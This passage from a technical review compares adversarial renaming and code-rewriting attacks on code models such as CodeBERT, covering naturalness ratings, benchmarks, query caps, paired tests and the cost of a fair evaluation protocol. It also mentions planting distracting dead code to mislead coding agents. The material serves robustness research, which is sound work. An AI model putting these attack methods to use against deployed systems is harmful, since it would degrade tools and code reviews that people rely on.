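The paper's text puts all four attacks at 2 or below, but BeamAttack is above 2. The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look. GPT-4 gave about 85% of MHM's programs the lowest score, so a rater who gave every program a 1 would have matched GPT-4 about as often as the programmers did. For ALERT, a rater who gave every program a 2 would have matched GPT-4 roughly 45% of the time and come within one point about 90% of the time.

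Correlations are more informative, because a constant answer can't produce one. The team trained a smaller model on GPT-4's scores, and that model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the programmers' ratings. Embedding similarity reached 0.46, while CodeBLEU and perplexity (how unexpected a language model finds the code) were close to zero. Embedding similarity is therefore a rough guide to naturalness, but not to behaviour.

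Harsh scoring by GPT-4 can't fully explain why ALERT scored 3.95 in one study and 1.94 in the other. The agreement rates imply that the programmers' average for ALERT was at most about 2.75, assuming the programs they rated had the same GPT-4 average as the rest. The studies also asked different questions about different code. Yang's raters judged highlighted names in short functions, while GPT-4 judged how well the replaced names suited the whole program, and its prompt described that program as adversarial.

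Even before any attack, the smaller model gave over 60% of functions a score of 4 or less, and 4% to 9% a score of 2 or less. A rule that accepted only programs with a perfect score of 5 would therefore reject most of the unaltered benchmark.

Duan and colleagues' raters judged the newer attacks more favorably. Twelve people rated 330 pairs of programs. Strike scored high on naturalness and about the same as ALERT and BeamAttack on similarity. CODA scored lower on both measures, probably because it borrows code from programs with a different label.

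### Does success come at the cost of naturalness?

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates generally produce code less similar to the original. They used four automatic measures: the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, embedding similarity, and the number of character edits. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest success rates and did worst on all four measures. ALERT did best on three, and ACCENT changed the smallest share of tokens.

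Two of these measures, changed identifiers and changed tokens, seem to rise with the success rate. On Juliet's Java programs, ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 0.14% of inputs and changed 0.05% of identifiers. A successful renaming changes at least one name, so if the 0.05% covered only successful attacks, the functions would need about 2,000 identifiers each. It must also include functions on which the attack failed and changed nothing. An attack that succeeds more often will therefore show more changed identifiers and tokens, even if each success needs the same number of renames.

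ALERT and ACCENT still do better than the random attacks on embedding similarity and character edits, which don't have this problem. But an attack can improve both its success rate and the quality of its programs. In Du and colleagues' tests, BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT while changing fewer identifiers (about 8% against 11%), and its programs were slightly more similar to the originals. GPT-4 also rated its programs as more natural than ALERT's.

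### Which successes should count

Yang and colleagues argue that an adversarial program has to look natural to people as well as run correctly. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or broken coding conventions. An attacker who needs a human reviewer's approval would gain little from an unnatural name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

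Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, add that unnatural tests can lead developers to fix weaknesses that rarely matter. They asked ten developers to judge how natural over 1,000 supposedly behaviour-preserving changes to buggy programs were. The developers found 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. Only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness came from natural changes, and the relative robustness of the repair tools depended on whether unnatural changes were counted.

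Other studies treat any behaviour-preserving change as a fair test. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of the field, describes metamorphic testing as checking models under changes that shouldn't affect the expected behaviour. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) acknowledges that renaming makes code harder for people to understand, and treats this as a reason to test models with it. If a model is supposed to work out what code does, a strange name shouldn't change its answer. Some attackers also don't need natural names, such as those who submit code to an automatic scanner that no person supervises.

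The choice can reverse a ranking. The table below takes the successes against CodeBERT in *Evaluate-and-Purify* and then keeps only those that GPT-4 scored 3 or higher:

| Attack | Clones, all successes | Clones, score of 3 or more | Summaries, all successes | Summaries, score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.6% | 0.2% | 90.6% | 1.2% |
| WIR-Random | 28.7% | 0.3% | 70.5% | 1.2% |
| BeamAttack | 17.5% | 2.5% | 44.7% | 19.1% |
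| ALERT | 11.1% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 9.4% |

MHM drops from first to last on clone detection and nearly ties for last on code summarization. The attacks could probably achieve higher rates than these filtered ones if they were required to use natural names, because each search stopped at its first success, even if the name was unnatural.

The naturalness view has a practical weakness because people don't agree on what "natural" means. Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers, and three were unsure how to apply the term to a code change. The team wrote explicit criteria to help. Their automatic measure separated natural from unnatural changes only moderately well (an AUC of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

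Choosing more natural names does not necessarily protect an attack from a defence. *Evaluate-and-Purify* trained a model to replace suspicious names with better ones. The replacements restored CodeBERT's correct answer on clone detection for 98.89% of ALERT's successful attacks and 98.58% of MHM's.

The opposing view is harder to defend when the system under test notices the edits. In some of their edits, Mahmud and colleagues planted dead code containing words from the bug report, to distract agents that search for those words. When they planted too much, agents often recognised the tampering and restored the original repository. The edits preserved behaviour, but the agents were no longer working on the altered code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files these edits could change.

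## What a fair common protocol would require

People compare attacks to answer different questions, which need different experiments. Someone designing a new attack wants to know which search algorithm makes the best use of its queries. Someone testing a code model wants to know which complete attack, with its own names, rewrites and stopping rules, will fool the model most often.

### Ranking algorithms or ranking attacks

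To rank search algorithms, a study has to hold everything else fixed: the candidate pool, the constraints, the victim model and the query cap. The pool should be a saved list of names for each input, because a model that generates names during each attack may produce different ones each time. The study should also enforce the constraints outside the search code, so that no algorithm can bypass them.

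To rank complete attacks, a study runs each one as its developers released it. It holds constant only the victim model, the inputs, the query cap and the rule for which altered programs are valid. An attack may then rank first because of the names it tries, its search method or its default settings, but someone who only wants to test a model doesn't need to know which.

A shared pool of names may seem unfair to an attack like ALERT, whose main contribution is its pool, because the experiment would leave out most of what was new about the attack.

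The solution is to run every algorithm with every pool. This tests ALERT's names with other searches, and ALERT's search with other names. Wen and colleagues' results contain a small piece of such a grid. Switching from context-based names to random strings added nearly eight points to MHM's search and almost nothing to the greedy one. How much a pool helps depends on the search, and a study of the released attacks alone couldn't have shown this. (MHM also made far more queries, which a common cap would prevent.)

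Some attacks are harder to separate into renaming and structural changes. CODA borrows both names and loop structures from other programs, and Strike's renaming stage starts from the program its structural stage produced. These attacks belong in a ranking of complete attacks, though a study could still test Strike's renaming stage separately.

### What existing benchmarks standardize

The open-source toolkit TextAttack keeps search algorithms, allowed changes and constraints in separate modules. This let Yoo and colleagues change the search algorithm while keeping the rest of the attack fixed, which is necessary for ranking algorithms. They attacked 1,000 texts from each of two datasets and 500 from a third. The toolkit didn't standardize how results are reported, though, and their query averages leave out failed attacks. They also omitted the Metropolis–Hastings attack whose evaluation they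 had criticized, because they couldn't replicate its results.

When an attack is too slow to test fully, any attack compared with it should be run on the same smaller sample. Huang, Huang and Zhang (2020) did this for image classifiers in *CORRATTACK*. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked those that the victim classified correctly, with a cap of 10,000 queries. Two of their baselines would have needed thousands of hours, so they ran these on only 20 images with a cap of 1,000, and reran their own attack on the same 20 images. Against one victim, their attack averaged 96 queries on the 20 images and 150 on the full set, so the baselines' 214 and 254 queries should be compared with 96.

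CorrAttack's most realistic test was on Google's paid image-recognition service, using ten images and a cap of 500 queries. It succeeded on eight images, only one more than each of two rivals.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers. It runs the same four attacks on every classifier, using each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Teams that submit a classifier have to share its weights, and the organizers run the evaluation themselves. They mark entries without weights as "unverified".

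The leaderboard also flags results that may be unreliable. One classifier's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but the standard attacks lowered it to 18.50%. When the organizers restarted one black-box attack 30 times instead of once, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They now flag any classifier whose robust accuracy drops by more than 0.2 points when that black-box attack is added to the gradient-based ones, since attacks with access to the model's internals should normally do better.

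RobustBench ranks defences, so it can't show which attack uses its queries best. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench also has no undefended classifiers for comparison. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers had tested new image attacks on the same two defended models so often that some attacks may have overfitted to them. Attacks on code may likewise have overfitted to CodeBERT.

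In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) come closest to ranking black-box attacks. They rebuilt 29 query-based image attacks from shared parts, such as a step that proposes a change and a step that decides whether to keep it. They publish the victim models' weights and clean accuracies, and report success rates with both mean and median query counts. However, their results describe the rebuilt attacks, which may behave differently from the originals.

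In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 image attacks and found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results. They also found five programming errors. Their benchmark leaves each attack's code unchanged and puts a counter between the attack and the victim model. All the attacks in it use gradients, but the counter would work just as well for black-box attacks on code.

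Attacks on code models don't seem to have a comparable benchmark in common use. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a GitHub search for attack and robustness tools that returned 338 projects, two of which the study uses. ReCode applies fixed changes to code, and OpenAttack attacks natural language, so it suits comments and task descriptions. Fixed changes are easy to repeat, but they involve no search and so have no query budget to compare.

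The two 2026 attack papers, on HogVul and Strike, each set up their own comparison. In *HogVul*, Yang and colleagues also used their own measure of query efficiency and a new metric for the diversity of the adversarial programs.

### The protocol, item by item

A protocol for code could borrow most of its parts from these benchmarks:

1. Publish each victim's weights and clean accuracy. The average change of about five points between Du and colleagues' study and *Evaluate-and-Purify*, probably due to newly trained victims, is about as large as Strike's lead over CODA on vulnerability detection.
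2. Use one list of eligible inputs for each victim. It should contain every input that the victim handles correctly and note which ones have a name to change. A ranking of renaming algorithms can leave out programs without names. In a ranking of complete attacks, a renaming attack should count as failing on them, because a structural attack might succeed.
3. State what the victim returns. An attack may see only the predicted label, the scores of the top few classes, or every score. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found papers that gave their baselines less information or fewer resources than the new attack. When they strengthened one such baseline with local stand-ins for the victim, it overturned the original paper's claim.
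4. Count queries outside the attack's own code. Cinà and colleagues reset their counter for each input and stop the attack at the cap. A limit on iterations wouldn't be enough, because one attack may make one query per iteration and another thirty. The counter should include queries that rank names and every program in a batch. Either all attacks should have a cache for repeated programs or none should. Queries made in advance on other programs belong in a separate total.
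5. Report success at several caps, such as 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 queries. A single run to 5,000 gives all four figures, unless the attack plans its search around the cap. The lowest cap is relevant to a service that limits requests, and the highest to a tester with a private copy of the model.
6. Include failed searches in the averages, and record whether each one reached the cap or ran out of names. If someone restarts a search that ran out, with the names in a different order, the study should list this as a separate algorithm.
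7. Report helper-model requests and running time separately from queries. Duan and colleagues do this for Strike. Suya and colleagues argue that time is the fairer limit for attacks that do most of their work on a local model, because a faster attack can then run for more iterations. All the attacks would need to run on the same hardware.
8. Apply the same validity check to every attack before a success counts. Duan and colleagues checked Strike's final programs after the search had ended. It would be better to run quick static checks on each candidate before the victim sees it. An execution test, where one is possible, can wait until a candidate fools the victim. If the candidate fails the test, the search continues.
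9. Repeat attacks that make random choices with several seeds, and use more than one checkpoint of each victim if possible.
10. Compare attacks input by input, using a paired statistical test.
11. Release a log with one row for each attack, input and seed. Each row should give the query at which the attack first succeeded, the query at which it stopped and the reason, the number of names in the program, the helper requests, the running time and the final program.

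The log is the most important item because it makes disagreements about the others matter less. Anyone could use it to recalculate the success rate at any query cap up to the largest tested, and the mean or median number of queries. Someone who prefers a stricter validity check could apply it to the saved programs. Researchers could also add a new attack without rerunning the old ones, as AttackBench allows.

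Researchers could also use the log to count the inputs that at least one attack has solved. Cinà and colleagues use the best result from any attack on each image as a stand-in for the unknown optimum. For code, the share of inputs solved by at least one attack is a lower bound on the share that have an adversarial example. Suppose one attack succeeds on 54% of inputs. If all the attacks together solve 60%, that attack has found nine tenths of the known successes, but if they solve 95%, it has missed many inputs that another attack could solve.

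### Testing the difference between two attacks

Duan and colleagues' statistical analysis is a good example to follow. They averaged each attack's results on each input over three runs, so an attack that succeeded twice on an input would score two thirds. They then compared Strike with each baseline using a paired permutation test.

The test starts with the difference between the two attacks' scores on each input. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to have the higher score on any given input. The test therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, then takes the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large an average difference chance alone tends to produce. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the actual average.

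Suppose attacks A and B each run once on the same 1,000 inputs. Both succeed on 400, only A on 60, only B on 35, and neither on 505, so A's success rate is 46.0% and B's is 43.5%. If the attacks were equally good, the 95 inputs on which they disagree would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 35 about 1.4% of the time. A test that treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of inputs would give a p-value of about 26%, so the difference would not appear statistically significant.

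A p-value of 1.4% is weaker evidence if it is the smallest of several. With nine independent tests and no real differences, there is a 37% chance that at least one p-value will be below 5%. Duan and colleagues allow for this with Holm's correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests, the smallest has to be at most 5%/9, or 0.56%, the next at most 5%/8, or 0.63%, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that difference and all the remaining ones are treated as not significant. If 1.4% were the smallest of nine p-values, none of the nine differences would be significant.

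Even a significant result applies only to the checkpoints tested, however many inputs the study used. In clone detection, several pairs may contain the same function. Their results aren't independent, so the test should flip their signs together.

### Choices that remain difficult

A cap can apply to each input or to each identifier. With 500 queries per input, an attack can make 250 tries per name on a function with two names, but only 25 per name on a function with twenty. With 100 queries per name, it can make 200 queries on the first function and 2,000 on the second. The cap per input should probably be the main one, since a service that limits requests does so regardless of how many variables a program has. The cap per name is more useful for testing whether an algorithm can handle long programs. Researchers can report results under both caps from the same log, because a run to 5,000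 queries covers a cap of 100 per name for any function with up to 50 names.

Deciding how much to tune the baselines is also hard. Duan and colleagues used the recommended settings, while Huang, Huang and Zhang tuned two of their baselines, gave a third baseline features that its own paper doesn't mention, and kept the published settings for several others. The recommended settings make sense for ranking complete attacks, because they are part of what the developers released. If the goal is to rank algorithms, each one should get the same amount of tuning on inputs outside the test set.

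Tuning every algorithm equally can take many queries. Trying 20 settings on 100 inputs, with a cap of 2,000 queries per attack, takes up to 4 million queries. Tuning five algorithms on one victim for each of three tasks would take up to 60 million. With three pools and three victims per task, tuning every combination separately would take up to 540 million, so tuning each algorithm once per task would be more practical.

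Some attacks work on only some tasks, which makes overall averages misleading. In Duan and colleagues' results, ALERT averages about 43% over three tasks, and BeamAttack averages about 26% over the two on which they could run it. On those two tasks, ALERT averages 33%, which narrows the gap from about 17 points to 7. A leaderboard should compare each pair of attacks only on the tasks they share and list separately which tasks each attack can handle.

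Many newer victim models return text without a score for each possible answer. Zheng and colleagues rank attacks that see only the final decision separately from attacks that see scores, and a code benchmark should do the same. An attacker could estimate a score by asking the same question ten times and counting the correct answers. But a cap of 2,000 queries would then allow only 200 candidate programs, and the estimates would be rough, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true chance of a correct answer were 50%.

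Randomness in a victim model's answers also makes it unclear what counts as a success. If a model gives a wrong answer once in ten tries on the original program, an attack could succeed just by asking often enough. Croce and colleagues excluded randomized classifiers from their leaderboard, partly because their decisions on the same input may vary between runs. A code benchmark could turn off random sampling where the model allows it. Otherwise, it could require a wrong answer in most repeated runs, such as four out of five, and count all five as queries.

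A paid model can change without notice, which may prevent a later team from repeating the experiment, so the main ranking should use victim models with published weights. A smaller test on paid models could name the exact version, run all the attacks during the same few days, and save every response. It could also submit a fixed set of unaltered programs at the beginning and end to see whether the model had changed. This test could be larger than Huang, Huang and Zhang's ten images. Five attacks on 100 inputs, each capped at 500 queries per input, would make at most 250,000 queries. At 500 tokens per program and an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the input would cost about $125.

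### What a full grid would cost

A study with five search algorithms, three pools, three victims and three tasks would have 135 combinations. With 1,000 inputs for each combination and a cap of 2,000 queries per attack, it would run 135,000 attacks and make at most 270 million queries. Du and colleagues made over 100 million queries for a single paper, so the full grid would be at most about two and a half times as large.

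The actual total would probably be much lower, because searches stop when they succeed or run out of names. Five of the searches in Wen and colleagues' comparison (greedy, genetic, beam, RNNS and PWVS) averaged about 560 queries per input. At that rate, the grid would take about 76 million queries.

The time needed to run 270 million queries depends heavily on the software. MHM made about six queries per second in Du and colleagues' study, and at that speed the queries would take about 17 months. The hardware should be able to go much faster. CodeBERT needs roughly 130 billion operations to read 512 tokens, so a graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations per second could answer nearly 400 queries per second and finish in about eight days if every task were classification. Summarization would take longer because the victim model generates its answer token by token.

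Most searches need the model's answer on one program before they can choose the next, so reaching this speed would require attacking many inputs at once. That wouldn't work for an attack like Lv and colleagues' BufferSearch, which learns from one input before it attacks the next.

Testing fewer inputs would reduce the cost in proportion, while the margin of error would grow more slowly:

| Inputs per combination | Maximum queries | Margin for one success rate | Margin for the difference between two attacks |
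|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 270 million | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 135 million | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 250 | 67.5 million | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 27 million | 9.8 points | 6.2 points |

These 95% margins assume success rates near 50% and two attacks that disagree on 10% of inputs, with the disagreements split almost evenly. With 500 inputs, the study could still detect a difference of about three points between two attacks, using half as many queries.

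There is some evidence that a sample of 1,000 is large enough. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, one from each class. The overall success rates and query counts varied little between the sets, and the attacks' ranking stayed consistent with the main results. Individual images varied a great deal, so these results don't justify using only a few dozen. A sample of programs should include short and long functions in the same proportions as the full test set, because program length affects both success and query counts. Authorship attribution has only 132 test files, so a study should use all of them.

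Sampling can also make higher caps practical. Running all 135,000 attacks to 5,000 queries could take 675 million queries. A study could instead stop most attacks at 500 queries and continue to 5,000 only for 200 inputs per combination, chosen at random before the experiment. This would take at most 189 million queries, with 67.5 million for the first stage and 121.5 million for the second. That is fewer than the original grid could take with its cap of 2,000, though the results above 500 queries would be less precise.

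Repeating the grid with five seeds would take five times as many queries. For a fixed number of attacks, adding new inputs usually gives a more precise success rate than repeating old ones, because repetition reduces only the randomness in the search. A study could therefore use extra seeds on a subset of inputs, and only for algorithms that make random choices. Extra checkpoints are probably a better use of the queries. Attacking 333 inputs on each of three checkpoints takes about as many queries as attacking 1,000 on one, and it would show whether the ranking holds when someone retrains the victim model.
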